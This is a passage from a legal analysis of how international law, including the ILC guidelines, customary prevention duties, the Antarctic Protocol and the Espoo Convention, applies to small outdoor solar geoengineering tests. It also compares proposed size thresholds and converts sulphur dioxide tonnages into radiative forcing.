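The International Law Commission's *Protection of the atmosphere* (2021), a set of twelve non-binding guidelines, deals with geoengineering directly. It distinguishes atmospheric pollution, which has harmful effects beyond the state of origin, from atmospheric degradation, which alters the atmosphere globally, as ozone loss and climate change do. In both cases the effects must be significant, in the same sense as in the Commission's 2001 text, and of a kind that endangers human life and health and the natural environment.

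Guideline 4 calls for an environmental impact assessment (EIA) of activities "likely to cause significant adverse impact" on the atmosphere. The word "likely", which comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, could mislead an official into overlooking a low probability of disaster, which counts as a risk under the 2001 articles. Since the International Court of Justice asks whether there is a *risk* of significant harm, a careful government should use the 2001 definition for screening.

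The International Law Commission considered the duty to prevent pollution across borders firmly established in customary law, but the duty to prevent global degradation "still somewhat unsettled". The Court's 2025 opinion has since removed much of that doubt for the climate.

Guideline 7, the most relevant to solar geoengineering, covers "activities aimed at intentional large-scale modification of the atmosphere". These "should only be conducted with prudence and caution", and are subject to any applicable rules of international law, including those on EIAs. The commentary expressly mentions stratospheric particles, brighter clouds and reflectors in space. The Commission did not seek to authorise or prohibit these techniques, and it chose "should" to encourage states to develop rules.

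The Commission did not define "large-scale", so the term could refer to the mass of material, the area affected, the duration or the change in climate. A release of a few kilograms is small by any of these measures. A release of several thousand tonnes is harder to classify, because the particles could spread around much of the globe and still not change its temperature detectably. If a ship brightened clouds for a month beside another country's coral reef, that country might have good reason to worry, but few people would call this a large-scale modification of the atmosphere.

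The words "aimed at" are also open to argument. If a company declares that it intends to cool the planet and then launches its first two kilograms of material, an opponent could say that the flight is already aimed at large-scale modification. It is more natural to judge the aim by the activity itself, and the aim of a flight that measures how particles clump together is to collect data. But Guideline 7 would still apply to a very large release, even if its organisers called it research. The Commission quoted a 1963 warning from the World Meteorological Organization that states should evaluate the consequences and reach international arrangements before any *experiment* on large-scale weather modification.

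A test that falls outside Guideline 7 is exempt only from that guideline's general call for prudence and caution. Guideline 4 and the customary duty to check for risk can still apply, because neither sets a minimum size for a test.

### Precaution

Some arguments against small tests would hold even if everyone agreed that the amount of material was tiny. One, based on precaution, is that a government can hardly claim the probability of a disaster is low if nobody knows what it is. The International Law Commission accepted in its June draft that the duty of prevention could require measures taken out of "abundant caution", without full scientific certainty, to avoid serious or irreversible damage. Ruddigkeit and colleagues find a similar idea in the preamble to the Convention on Biological Diversity. They also note that the parties reaffirmed their 2010 decision on geoengineering in 2012,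 2016 and 2024. That decision concerns activities that "may affect biodiversity", a lower threshold than significant harm.

The reply to this argument is that uncertainty about the technology is different from uncertainty about the test. Scientists can put an upper limit on what a few kilograms of a familiar mineral might do, even though they cannot say what decades of deployment would do to the monsoon. The non-binding decision on biodiversity exempts small-scale studies. The International Law Commission held that, in general, the state of origin does not bear the risk of consequences that nobody could foresee. The Commission's 2021 guidelines add no support for the argument because they omit the precautionary principle, though the Commission stressed that the omission did not make the principle irrelevant.

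This reply seems right for a few kilograms of a well-studied material, but it gets weaker as the release grows or the material becomes less familiar. With thousands of tonnes of a newly engineered particle, scientists might not be able to set a reassuring upper limit, and a government that still had doubts should order a full EIA.

### Unwanted particles and sovereignty

A second argument would make the amount of damage irrelevant. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases, Australia argued among other things that radioactive fallout landing on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty. It claimed the right to decide whether its people should be exposed, so on this point it did not need to prove that the fallout had made anyone ill. A country could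 use the same reasoning to object to any geoengineering test whose particles landed on its territory.

In June 1973 the Court ordered France, as an interim measure, to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. In 1974 it ended the case without ruling on Australia's claim, because France had announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere.

Older law on air pollution conflicts with a rule against all unwanted deposition. The *Trail Smelter* arbitration concerned fumes from a Canadian smelter that drifted into the American state of Washington. According to Murase's *Third report on the protection of the atmosphere* (2016), the tribunal held that a state may not allow such fumes to injure another if the case is "of serious consequence" and there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. A rule against all unwanted deposition would also contradict the International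 Law Commission, which expects states to tolerate effects that are less than significant, and it would make almost every chimney near a border unlawful. Australia's claim was also much more sympathetic than a complaint about a few grams of chalk would be, because fallout was a recognised danger to health.

A balloon that drifts into another country's airspace without permission may violate that country's sovereignty even if it is harmless, much as Nicaragua violated Costa Rica's by digging channels on its soil. In 2021 the International Law Commission distinguished airspace, over which each state has complete and exclusive sovereignty, from the atmosphere, which moves constantly across borders. Officials screening a test should therefore ask where both the balloon and the particles will go.

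### A step towards deployment

The International Law Commission considers only physical consequences, which weakens the most common objection to a test, that it leads towards deployment. Under the Commission's June draft, the consequences must not flow "from an intervening policy decision". The final commentary omits those words but keeps the example of stockpiled weapons, so the omission probably changes little.

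The Commission excluded harm from economic and social policies to keep the subject manageable, and it did not claim that custom permits such harm. A government opposed to the test could therefore argue that customary law goes further than the articles. Proving this would be much harder, because the government would have to show that states generally accept a duty to prevent harm that depends on someone else's later decision.

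Supporters of research can also reply that deployment would need its own screening, and that a risk of significant harm would be easy to establish at that scale. This is a good answer only if the government is free to stop after the test. If it has already paid for the aircraft and agreed a timetable for larger releases, it must consider the cumulative effects of the whole series.

### Three readings of the duty of prevention

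The dispute about deployment raises the broader question of how far the duty of prevention restricts a technology before it has harmed anyone. In *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, Sulyok (2025), an international lawyer at Durham University, sets out three possible readings and favours a strong duty.

The strictest reading bans technologies that cause significant harm across borders. Sulyok compares this to the European Union's ban on certain uses of AI. States could not deploy solar geoengineering unless they could exclude such harm with certainty, which nobody can do at present. If the ban covers only deployment, a small, harmless test would remain lawful. But Sulyok also writes that states could not *develop* such technologies, and a test is part of development even if it harms nobody.

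A ban on harmless tests is hard to reconcile with the Court's 2015 judgment. Under that judgment, a state need not carry out an EIA for an activity that poses no risk of significant harm, so the same duty can hardly prohibit the activity. Requiring certainty that a test is harmless also goes beyond the Commission's definition of risk, which excludes very low probabilities of harm that is significant but not disastrous.

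Another reading permits the technology if states observe legal safeguards, most of them procedural. Sulyok sees this approach in Guideline 7. (She lists full disclosure as one of the guideline's requirements, but the Commission put it only in the commentary.) A small test could go ahead after a genuine screening, with precautions suited to its size. Deployment would require an EIA and probably talks with a great many countries, and the state would still have to prevent significant harm. Sulyok notes that some scientific projections cast doubt on whether anyone could deploy solar geoengineering without harm abroad. If those projections are right, the safeguards would prevent deployment almost as effectively as a ban.

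The weakest reading lets a state use the technology as long as it carries out an EIA and takes steps to make harm less likely or less severe. A small test with no foreseeable side effects would face hardly any restriction, and a deployment could go ahead even if its planners expected harm. Sulyok rejects this reading, citing the Court's reasoning in the *Bosnian Genocide* case that a state cannot have satisfied a duty to prevent something in which it actively took part. This is a strong objection to a deployment that a government knows will harm its neighbours, but it does not apply to a test that harms nobody.

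Sulyok also wrote that no court had found a breach of the forward-looking part of the duty where there was no actual harm. This seems to understate the case law, given the Court's ruling against Costa Rica over its road. The reading based on safeguards best fits both the Court's sequence of screening, assessment and consultation and its 2025 opinion, published two months after her article, in which it urged prudence and caution.

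Sulyok leaves open whether a state owes less care for research than for deployment. Since the required care rises with the hazard, the purpose of a release should matter much less than its size and contents. An experiment that releases thousands of tonnes would require far more care than a release of a few kilograms by a company that already sells cooling.

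## How small is small enough

No court has set a numerical threshold for "significant" harm, and no treaty sets a quantity of particles below which a test is exempt from the duties to assess and notify. Scientists and advisory bodies have proposed limits. These don't bind states, but an official screening a test can use them as a check if the official knows what each limit measures and how its proposers wanted tests above and below it to be treated.

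### Two lines from 2013

The best-known proposal measures an experiment's size by its radiative forcing, the change it causes in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would produce a forcing of nearly 4 watts per square metre. Outdoor tests produce so much less that their forcing is easier to express in microwatts (millionths of a watt) per square metre.

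In *End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research*, Parson and Keith (2013) suggested two thresholds, both averaged over the globe and a year. Above about 10,000 microwatts (0.01 watts), scientists and governments would commit to a moratorium. Parson and Keith chose this level because the global climate's response to it might be barely detectable. Below about 1 microwatt, research could go ahead under light rules. Organisers would register their plans in advance, publish their results in full, and follow the same environmental standards wherever they worked, so that nobody could gain by choosing a lenient country.

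Parson is a law professor, and Keith is a scientist who was developing a stratospheric experiment at the time, as he disclosed in the article. They presented their proposal as a bargain in which a firm ban on large interventions would reassure the public enough to let small ones proceed. They offered both numbers as examples.

The upper threshold is 10,000 times the lower one, and Parson and Keith deliberately made no proposal for tests in between. They expected such tests to add little scientific value, so they thought nobody was likely to attempt one soon, but researchers have since planned one well inside that range.

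### The National Academies' limits

The US National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021) proposed limits on both the mass of material released and the resulting change in temperature. One experiment could release at most 1,000 kg and change the average global surface temperature by at most a ten-millionth of a degree. All experiments worldwide could together release at most 10,000 kg a year and change the temperature by at most a millionth of a degree. The report's committee added the worldwide limits because several countries could each respect the limit for one experiment but together cause a larger disturbance.

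The temperature limits apply over a 100-year reference period, so the same scale can cover both short-lived sea salt and much longer-lived stratospheric particles.

The committee said it set the temperature limit for one experiment a hundred times below what scientists can currently detect. This implies that they can detect a change of a hundred-thousandth of a degree. But published estimates of a single year's global temperature are uncertain by several hundredths of a degree, thousands of times more. The 100-year reference period may account for part of the difference, but the limit still looks far stricter than the committee described.

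These limits are ceilings and do not exempt smaller tests from review. The Academies' committee wanted every outdoor release, even one of half a tonne, to go through a permit system and an impact assessment, including a check for local effects such as too much salt reaching a sensitive ecosystem. It also wanted a separate assessment of social and political effects. Releases above the limits would have to wait until a review had set new limits.

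The mass limits also assume that the material is relatively inert and has low toxicity. To show how small a tonne is, the committee noted that aircraft in difficulty have dumped up to 53,000 kg of fuel at a time. The comparison is useful for the public, but mass is a poor guide to which of two different substances does more damage.

### Limits without a number

According to SRM360's *The European Commission Receives Recommendations on SRM*, the Commission's scientific advisers recommended in December 2024 that outdoor research stay small and that governments place a moratorium on large experiments. They proposed no figure, but defined large experiments as those with a risk of significant effects across borders and harm beyond the place of the test. This definition is very close to the threshold in customary international law, so it gives a screening official no independent check. The official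 has to answer the legal question first to decide whether a test is large.

The advisers also recommended a global agreement with stricter wording. It would allow only outdoor research that poses no risk of environmental or social harm, whether local or across borders. This wording omits "significant", and a country could easily claim that even a harmless balloon flight had caused social harm by inflaming a dispute. The same flight could go ahead under the moratorium alone.

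ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, limits how long an experiment's effects may last. Answering a request for information made in April 2025, it wrote that the effects of any outdoor experiment it funded would dissipate within 24 hours or be fully reversible. A short burst of sea-salt spray should meet this rule. Sulphur released in the stratosphere stays there for a year or more and nobody can collect it again, so on a strict reading even a kilogram would fail. A research team might reply that the effects of a kilogram become unmeasurable within hours, but it is unclear from ARIA's wording whether an unmeasurable effect still counts.

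### What researchers now plan to release

The most detailed plan comes from Reflective, the organisation behind the roadmap of 45 research activities announced in September 2026. Its phases are modelled on those of clinical trials. At gates between phases, independent bodies would compare the evidence with criteria set in advance, and the programme would stop or repeat work if the evidence did not meet them.

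In Phase 1, a modified aircraft would release about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide at a time, and instruments would follow the plume for two to four weeks. Smith (2025) considers a similar test plausible, perhaps by the end of this decade, in which a converted business jet releases a planeload of sulphur. According to Reflective, 10 tonnes would lower the temperature by no more than a hundred-thousandth of a degree and change pH by less than a millionth of a unit. The effect on ozone would be 30,000 times smaller than that of the La Soufrière eruption.

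These effects are tiny, yet a single release would be ten times the Academies' limit for one experiment and would use up their annual global limit. The total amount released is also unclear. Gruener describes Phase 1 releases as totalling roughly 10 tonnes, while the roadmap describes at least two field seasons with one or two such releases in each, or 20 to 40 tonnes. A government would have to settle the total before it could screen the experiment.

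Phase 2 is much larger. In Reflective's *Aerosol evolution and transport experiment*, aircraft would release about 25,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in one hemisphere over a season, at around 250 tonnes a day. One or two converted wide-body airliners could do this. The release has to be this large for instruments to distinguish the particles from the natural background for many months. Reflective expects no effect on the climate. But it acknowledges that the aircraft and ground equipment would be close to those needed for deployment, and that a decision to go ahead would probably mean someone was seriously considering deployment.

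Some engineers use "small" far more loosely. *From Particles to Policy* and similar papers plan for full-scale systems. *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (2026), which sets out requirements for manufactured particles, treats a forcing of about 0.3 watts per square metre as intermediate and anything far below that as small. That intermediate level is 30 times Parson and Keith's moratorium line. The paper uses these labels to specify how accurately operators must measure the forcing, not to propose legal limits. Still, a government that receives an application for a "small-scale" experiment should ask for the tonnage.

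### From a kilogram to a million tonnes

Suppose a programme releases 1 kg of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in its first year and then grows in stages to 1 tonne, 1,000 tonnes, 100,000 tonnes and 1 million tonnes a year. An official needs to convert these masses into radiative forcing to compare them with the proposed thresholds.

Reflective's *How much would experiments involving SO2 releases reduce our uncertainty* gives the results of four climate models. For each million tonnes of sulphur dioxide released per year, the models increase the average optical depth of the atmosphere, a measure of how much light the particles block, by between 0.008 and 0.014. The middle of that range is 0.011. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that each whole unit of optical depth in the stratosphere produces a forcing of about 20 watts per square metre. The conversion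 is therefore:

0.011 × 20 = 0.22 watts per square metre for each million tonnes a year

Rounded down, this is 0.2 watts per million tonnes, or 0.2 microwatts per tonne. (The forcing is negative because it cools the planet, but only its size matters here.) As a rough check, *From Particles to Policy* (2026) estimates that about 17 million tonnes of manufactured solid particles in the stratosphere would produce about 2.5 watts, or 0.15 watts per million tonnes. These particles behave differently from sulphur, but the two results are reasonably close.

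The official then multiplies each stage by 0.2 microwatts per tonne. For 1,000 tonnes, for example, the result is 200 microwatts.

Reflective puts 10 tonnes at less than 2 per cent of what the world's aircraft emit in a day, which implies that aviation emits more than 500 tonnes a day. Industry and other human activities emit around 70 million tonnes a year. The Ruang eruption in Indonesia released roughly 300,000 tonnes in 2024, and Pinatubo released about 15 million in 1991.

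| Sulphur dioxide released in a year | Forcing (microwatts per square metre) | Comparison | Proposed numerical lines | Duties that would probably apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 0.0002 | Less than a fifth of a second of aviation | Below all of them | Written screening |
| 1 tonne | 0.2 | Less than three minutes of aviation | At the National Academies' mass limit for one experiment; below Parson and Keith's lower line | Written screening |
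| 1,000 tonnes | 200 | Less than two days of aviation; about seven minutes of all human emissions | 100 times the Academies' yearly limit for the world; in Parson and Keith's gap | Screening with modelling; an EIA if that leaves a risk of significant harm |
| 100,000 tonnes | 20,000 | A third of Ruang; about half a day of all human emissions | Twice Parson and Keith's moratorium line | EIA; notification and consultation if it confirms the risk |
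| 1 million tonnes | 200,000 | Three times Ruang; a fifteenth of Pinatubo | 20 times the moratorium line | EIA, notification and consultation, possibly with every state |

By the same arithmetic, Parson and Keith's lower line corresponds to about 5 tonnes a year and their upper line to about 50,000. Reflective's 10-tonne release would produce about 2 microwatts, slightly above the lower line. Its Phase 2 experiment would produce about 5,000 microwatts, half the moratorium level.

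These figures are approximate because the four models simulated a large deployment lasting decades, and a single plume may behave differently. If the true conversion were half as large, the 100,000-tonne stage would fall right on the moratorium line. The first three stages are so far apart that an error of this size would not move them across any of the lines in the table except the Academies' temperature limit.

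That limit is awkward to apply to a single release. Reflective estimates that each million tonnes a year, kept up for decades, would cool the planet by 0.07 to 0.17 degrees. Scaled down proportionally, one tonne every year would cool it by about a ten-millionth of a degree, which is the Academies' limit for one experiment. A single one-tonne release would have a much smaller effect over a century, so for stratospheric sulphur the mass limit is the one that matters in practice.

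The comparisons with aircraft and industry also make the stages look less harmful than they are. Rain removes most of the sulphur from chimneys within days, whereas sulphur in the stratosphere lasts far longer and affects the climate much more per tonne. Volcanoes are a fairer comparison because they also put sulphur in the stratosphere.

By the same conversion, the Ruang eruption produced about 60,000 microwatts, six times Parson and Keith's moratorium line, yet Reflective reports that it had no measurable effect on the climate. That would be a weak reason for a government to conclude that a 100,000-tonne release, a third as large, cannot risk significant harm and needs no EIA. An eruption is over in days, while a programme may repeat the release every year, and an undetectable change in the global climate does not rule out damage to ozone. The government also has to consider cumulative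 effects, and it would know that the next stage was ten times larger. But if it did an honest EIA, it could well find that the release posed no risk of significant harm, and customary law would then not require it to notify anyone.

The argument is much harder to sustain at 1 million tonnes a year. A programme of that size would aim to cool the planet by about a tenth of a degree, and no government could confidently rule out effects on another country's rainfall. If the organisers had announced all five stages at the start, the duty to consider cumulative effects would apply from the first kilogram.

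### What forcing leaves out

Forcing is a good measure of how strongly a release disturbs the global energy balance. The legal duties, however, concern harm to particular places, and that harm may depend very little on the size of the global disturbance.

Averaging over the whole Earth hides local effects. The Academies give the example of a ship that makes clouds more than 15 per cent more reflective for six hours over 2,500 square kilometres, an area about the size of Luxembourg. Conditions beneath the clouds would change noticeably for an afternoon, but the test would stay within the Academies' temperature limit because the area is only about one part in 200,000 of the Earth's surface. Nobody would have reason to object to such a test in mid-ocean, but they might if it were repeated every day for a season over another country's reef or fishing ground, where the salt it deposited might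 matter more than the shade.

Distance from a border is not part of the calculation either. A tonne of particles released over the middle of a continent produces about the same forcing as a tonne released at the same height just upwind of a neighbour's lake. That distance matters most when something goes wrong, for example when a container breaks open and drops its load in one place.

In such an accident, low forcing may even be a sign of trouble. If particles clump together and fall out of the stratosphere early, they reflect little sunlight, so the test looks small when measured by forcing, even though all of the material still comes down to the surface.

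Effects on ozone need a separate calculation, because two materials with the same forcing can affect stratospheric chemistry quite differently, depending on the surface area of the particles and the reactions on them. *Composite sub-micron solid particles* sets separate limits for ozone change, halogen gases (which destroy ozone) and sulphate surface area. A government could sensibly do the same.

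None of this is likely to change the outcome for a test that releases a few kilograms of sulphur, because every effect is negligible. Forcing is most misleading for tests of marine cloud brightening near a coast and of new materials whose toxicity nobody has studied. For those tests, an official would learn more from a map and a toxicology report than from any numerical threshold.

### The detection problem

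A test large enough to show how the climate responds is close to deployment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concluded that researchers could evaluate the full range of effects only through some form of outdoor deployment.

The cooling per tonne of sulphur is the amount of light the particles block per tonne multiplied by how much the planet cools for a given amount of blocked light. Tests can measure the blocked light, because instruments can follow the particles. The cooling also depends on how the oceans, clouds and land respond, and a test that leaves the climate unchanged cannot measure that response. In Reflective's study of uncertainty, the climate's response accounts for 46 per cent of the disagreement among the four models about cooling per tonne.

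Reflective estimates that the 10-tonne experiments would remove about a quarter of the uncertainty in cooling per tonne. The 25,000-tonne experiment would raise that to at most two-thirds. Both estimates rest on strong assumptions, including a guess by Reflective's scientists about how much a small test would reveal about the largest particles.

Even a full deployment would take years to show its regional effects. Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, used existing simulations of five ways of injecting sulphur, each designed to cool the planet from about 1.5 to 1 degree above its pre-industrial temperature. They trained a statistical program to identify which of the five was in use from yearly temperature, rainfall and sea ice. It could do so reliably only 8 to 14 years after the start.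 The program needed many regions and variables together because no single region gave a clear enough signal.

The task in that study was harder than detecting whether anyone had deployed at all. Earlier work it cites found that a single strategy could be detected within about a decade. Uncoordinated injections at one latitude could be told apart after about two years. But all of these simulations cooled the whole planet by large fractions of a degree. A season's release of 25,000 tonnes, which should produce about 0.005 watts, could not reveal what a deployment would do to the monsoon.

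*Solar radiation modification* (SAPEA, 2024), the evidence review written for the European Commission's advisers, reports that some of its experts, but not all, thought even risky planetary-scale experiments might not yield evidence good enough for policy. If the doubters are right, a government could not justify a very large test merely by promising that it would settle the question.

Tests designed to reveal harm abroad are almost certain to require an environmental impact assessment and consultation. Small tests can still be informative. A 10-tonne test would resolve a quarter of the uncertainty about cooling, and the state responsible for it would probably owe other states nothing under customary law.

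Reflective's Phase 2 experiment is the hardest case. It would release 25,000 tonnes, about a twelfth as much as the Ruang eruption, so its organisers can reasonably argue that it would not risk significant harm. But it would also develop most of the equipment for deployment, and other governments would most want a say at that stage. Customary law may not give them one unless the EIA confirms a physical risk or the release is already part of a planned series that creates such a risk. Even without a legal duty, a state would be wise to consult, because failing to do so would carry considerable political risk.

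Detection also affects whether harm can be attributed to a test afterwards. If a drought followed a release of 100,000 tonnes, the country that suffered it could not show that the release was the cause, and the state of origin could not easily rule it out. Some engineers propose marking particles with the batch, place and date of release. This would help identify who released the particles, but not how they affected the weather.

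### A lower trigger in Antarctica and on the high seas

States have already agreed to assess scientific research at a much lower threshold than significant harm. The 1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty applies to the area south of 60 degrees south. It expressly covers scientific research programmes as well as tourism and other activities. The level of assessment depends on whether the impact on the Antarctic environment would be less than, equal to, or more than "minor or transitory":

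- **Less than minor or transitory.** The government makes a preliminary check under its national procedures, and the activity can go ahead at once.
- **Minor or transitory.** The organisers write an initial environmental evaluation, which describes the activity and considers alternatives and cumulative impacts. The activity can then proceed with suitable monitoring. Each government circulates a yearly list of these evaluations to the other parties.
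- **More than minor or transitory.** The organisers write a comprehensive environmental evaluation. The government publishes a draft and sends it to all the other parties, who have 90 days to comment. It cannot make its final decision until the parties have had the chance to consider the draft at their regular meeting, though this cannot delay the decision by more than 15 months.

The protocol's duties apply even without harm to another state, which makes sense on a continent where the parties have set aside the question of sovereignty. The duty to inform others also doesn't depend on a finding of serious risk. Under customary law, other states may never hear of a test that the government responsible for it considers safe. In Antarctica, they would at least find a moderately sized test on a list, and they could read about a large one before the decision on whether to go ahead.

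If the hypothetical sulphur programme operated from an Antarctic base, releasing a kilogram would probably require only a preliminary assessment. A few tonnes might well need an initial evaluation, and 1,000 tonnes would be hard to approve without a comprehensive one, because polar ozone is so sensitive. The protocol also requires governments to plan activities to avoid adverse effects on climate or weather patterns, which would count heavily against the larger releases. These rules apply to activities in the treaty area, so they would not cover a release elsewhere, even if the wind later carried the particles south.

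The Antarctic model has weaknesses. The parties have never agreed on what "minor or transitory" means, and the word "or" leaves it unclear how to treat an impact that is severe but brief. Each government also classifies its own projects, and governments have reserved comprehensive evaluations for a small share of activities, such as new stations and major drilling projects. Still, Antarctica has become one of the most intensively studied places on Earth with the protocol in place, which weakens the argument that assessing small experiments would stifle research.

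The 2023 agreement on marine biodiversity in areas beyond national jurisdiction, in force since January 2026, uses the same phrase for the high seas. A party must screen a planned activity if it may have more than a minor or transitory effect on the marine environment, or if its effects are "unknown or poorly understood". A full EIA is required only if there are reasonable grounds to expect substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes.

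The wording about unknown effects could bring many marine cloud brightening tests within the duty to screen, since researchers seldom run experiments whose effects they already understand. A party that then decides against a full EIA must publish the information behind its decision, and other parties have 40 days to register their views. They can therefore challenge a finding of no risk early, an opportunity that customary law does not provide. However, the agreement binds only its parties, so other governments can still screen their high-seas tests in private.

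## Checking whether the Espoo Convention applies

Most European countries, Canada and several states in the Caucasus and Central Asia are parties to the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context (the Espoo Convention), adopted in Espoo, Finland, in 1991 and in force since 1997. Customary international law allows a state to finish its whole assessment before it tells anyone, but the Convention requires it to notify the affected state near the start, so that the affected state can take part.

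The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers the treaty and publishes the amended text, UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017). An official with a planned test can work through it as five questions:

1. Are the state of origin and at least one state that the test might affect both parties? If not, the convention does not apply.
2. Does the test need a decision from a public authority under a national procedure? If not, it is not a "proposed activity" and the convention does not cover it.
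3. Does Appendix I list this kind of activity? If so, go straight to question 5.
4. Have the states concerned agreed under Article 2(5) to treat the test as if it were listed? If not, the convention's procedure does not apply.
5. Is the test likely to cause a significant adverse impact in another party's area? If so, the state of origin must follow Articles 3 to 7.

A test that falls outside the convention may still be subject to custom, because Article 2(10) preserves the parties' other obligations.

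### Which states are parties

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* lists 45 parties, including the European Union. Sweden, where Harvard researchers once planned to fly a balloon, ratified in 1992, and the United Kingdom ratified in 1997. The United States signed in 1991 but never ratified, so the convention does not oblige it to notify Canada of a test near their border. Israel, where the start-up Stardust was founded, has neither signed nor joined.

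The affected state must be a party too. Ireland, France and Norway could rely on the convention against a British test, but Iceland could not, because it signed without ratifying.

Membership does not always cover all of a country's territory or activities. The United Kingdom extended the convention to Gibraltar, Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, but the database shows no extension to its other overseas territories, such as the Falkland Islands. Canada excluded activities outside its federal government's powers over environmental assessment. Eight countries objected, several because they could not tell how much Canada had accepted.

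Countries outside the UNECE region cannot yet join the Espoo Convention. The parties agreed in 2001 to an amendment admitting them, and it has been in force since August 2014, according to the Bulgarian Ministry of Environment and Water's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*. But the parties may not consider an application until every state that was a party in February 2001 has ratified the amendment. In June 2026 the EU called on the last two, the United Kingdom and Armenia, to ratify it, according to the Council of the European Union's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2026). Until they do, Mexico, where Make Sunsets released its balloons, cannot join.

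### No listed category fits a test

Some small tests fall outside the convention because they need no permit. If anyone may launch a small balloon without asking permission, no authority takes a decision, so there is no "proposed activity". Customary international law, by contrast, requires the state to find out whether risky activities are taking place.

Appendix I lists 22 categories of activity, including oil refineries, nuclear reactors, motorways, large dams, wind farms and farms with more than 3,000 pigs. The original list had 17 categories, and the longer one binds only the parties that ratified a second amendment, in force since October 2017. Neither list covers weather modification or the release of particles to study the climate, so an official doesn't need to work out which version applies to an outdoor test.

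The list might cover supporting works, since it includes airports with a runway of at least 2,100 metres, integrated chemical installations and major stores of chemical products. A government that built an airport for injection flights would have to assess the airport if significant harm abroad was likely. A neighbouring country could then argue that the assessment must also cover the particles, because the documentation has to describe the activity's purpose. This argument has some force, but it would apply to few programmes. For example, the converted airliners that Reflective has in mind for its 25,000-tonne experiment could use existing runways.

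The convention's Implementation Committee, which reviews whether parties comply, has sometimes read the listed categories broadly. In November 2025 it found that France had breached the convention by extending the life of a nuclear reactor without a cross-border assessment, according to Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025). The finding still needed confirmation by the parties, who were due to meet in December 2026. But nuclear reactors are on the list, and the committee could include a solar geoengineering test only if some listed category could be read broadly enough to cover it.

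### Agreeing to treat a test as listed

Article 2(5) allows the convention to apply to activities that are not on the list. If one of the states concerned asks, they must discuss whether an unlisted activity is likely to cause significant harm across a border. If they agree that it is, they treat it as listed and the whole procedure applies. The state of origin would breach the convention by refusing to talk, but it can talk in good faith and still disagree, so in effect it has a veto.

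Appendix III suggests three criteria for these discussions, and each works a little oddly for outdoor tests:

- **Size.** The states ask whether the activity is large "for the type of the activity". A 10-tonne release of sulphur dioxide would be very large beside earlier stratospheric tests, although its physical effects would be tiny. The criterion works better for pig farms, where everyone knows what a normal one looks like.
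- **Location.** The states look for places of special sensitivity, such as protected wetlands, national parks and nature reserves. This could matter a great deal for sea-salt spraying near a marine reserve. It is less informative about particles released 20 kilometres up, which will not stay above the launch site.
- **Effects.** The states consider effects that are "particularly complex and potentially adverse", including serious effects on people or valued species. Stratospheric chemistry is certainly complex, but a few kilograms of a familiar mineral would have no serious effect on anyone.

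The states must also consider activities far from a border if their effects could appear far from the site, so the Convention could still apply to an experiment launched from the middle of a large country.

On these criteria, a neighbouring state would have a weak case against a single small balloon flight, a reasonable one against a season of cloud brightening beside its reserve, and a stronger one against the 25,000-tonne experiment. However, the state of origin would also have the most to lose by agreeing with its neighbour about the 25,000-tonne experiment.

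Neighbouring countries could avoid arguing over each test by agreeing in advance which ones need a cross-border assessment. UNECE's *Guidance on the Practical Application of the Espoo Convention* suggests that agreements between parties name extra activities that always require one. Britain and Ireland, for example, could add any release above a certain tonnage. This would be much quicker than changing Appendix I for all parties, since the current list, adopted in 2004, took thirteen years to come into force.

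### Impacts "exclusively of a global nature"

The convention covers a listed activity only if it has a transboundary impact. It defines this as an impact, "not exclusively of a global nature", in an area under one party's jurisdiction, caused by an activity whose physical origin is at least partly in an area under another's.

The convention does not explain its wording on global impacts. Warming from carbon dioxide is the obvious example of an impact that this wording excludes. The gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a power station's emissions warm a neighbouring country no more than they would from another continent.

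The exclusion for purely global impacts hardly matters for marine cloud brightening, since most of the effect stays near the spraying. If a ship off the Irish coast sprayed salt that drifted into British waters, the impact would not be exclusively global. Location is usually what keeps the convention from applying to these tests. The high seas are not under any party's jurisdiction, so harm there does not count. A test from a ship on the high seas also seems to fall outside the convention, because it does not originate in an area under any party's jurisdiction.

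Stratospheric tests are harder to classify. The particles spread around much of the globe, but unevenly, and in the first weeks the plume passes over only some countries. Any ozone loss might be greater at some latitudes, and the sulphur eventually comes down in particular places. If a large release caused harm through ozone loss or sulphur deposition, the impact would not be exclusively global, however far the particles had travelled.

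The convention is less clear about harm that reaches a country through a change in the world's climate, such as a loss of rainfall. A government could argue that this is a global impact even if only one region suffers a drought. Otherwise, it could say, the exclusion would mean very little, because the warming caused by carbon dioxide also affects regions differently. A neighbour could reply that the word "exclusively" must have a purpose, and that the convention's definition of an impact expressly includes effects on climate. UNECE's guidance gives the neighbour some support, because it lists activities "with linkages to climate change" among those that can have long-range impacts.

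The neighbour's reading fits the convention's wording better, but the government's objection is serious and the question remains open. The exclusion would rarely decide the outcome for a small test, because such a test has no significant impact of any kind. It would matter most for deployment, where a government might, perversely, have a better argument for ignoring the convention as its programme became more global. Customary international law also protects the climate system and has no such exclusion.

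### When the state of origin tells nobody

Under Article 3(7), a party that expects significant harm from a listed activity but has not been notified can ask for information and discussions. If the two states cannot agree whether such harm is likely, either can take the question to an inquiry commission, unless they choose another way to settle it.

The commission has three members. Each side appoints a scientific or technical expert, and those two choose a president who is not a national of either state. If one side refuses to appoint anyone, the head of UNECE eventually makes the appointment. If one side does not take part, the commission can continue without it. The commission should give its opinion within two months of being set up, or four if it needs an extension. The two sides normally share the costs equally.

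Romania used this procedure against Ukraine over the Bystroe Canal, a shipping route through the Danube Delta. Ukraine approved the first phase in April 2004 and began work the next month. It had sent Romania some notes about the project but did not follow the convention's procedure because it thought significant harm across the border unlikely. Romania asked for an inquiry in August 2004.

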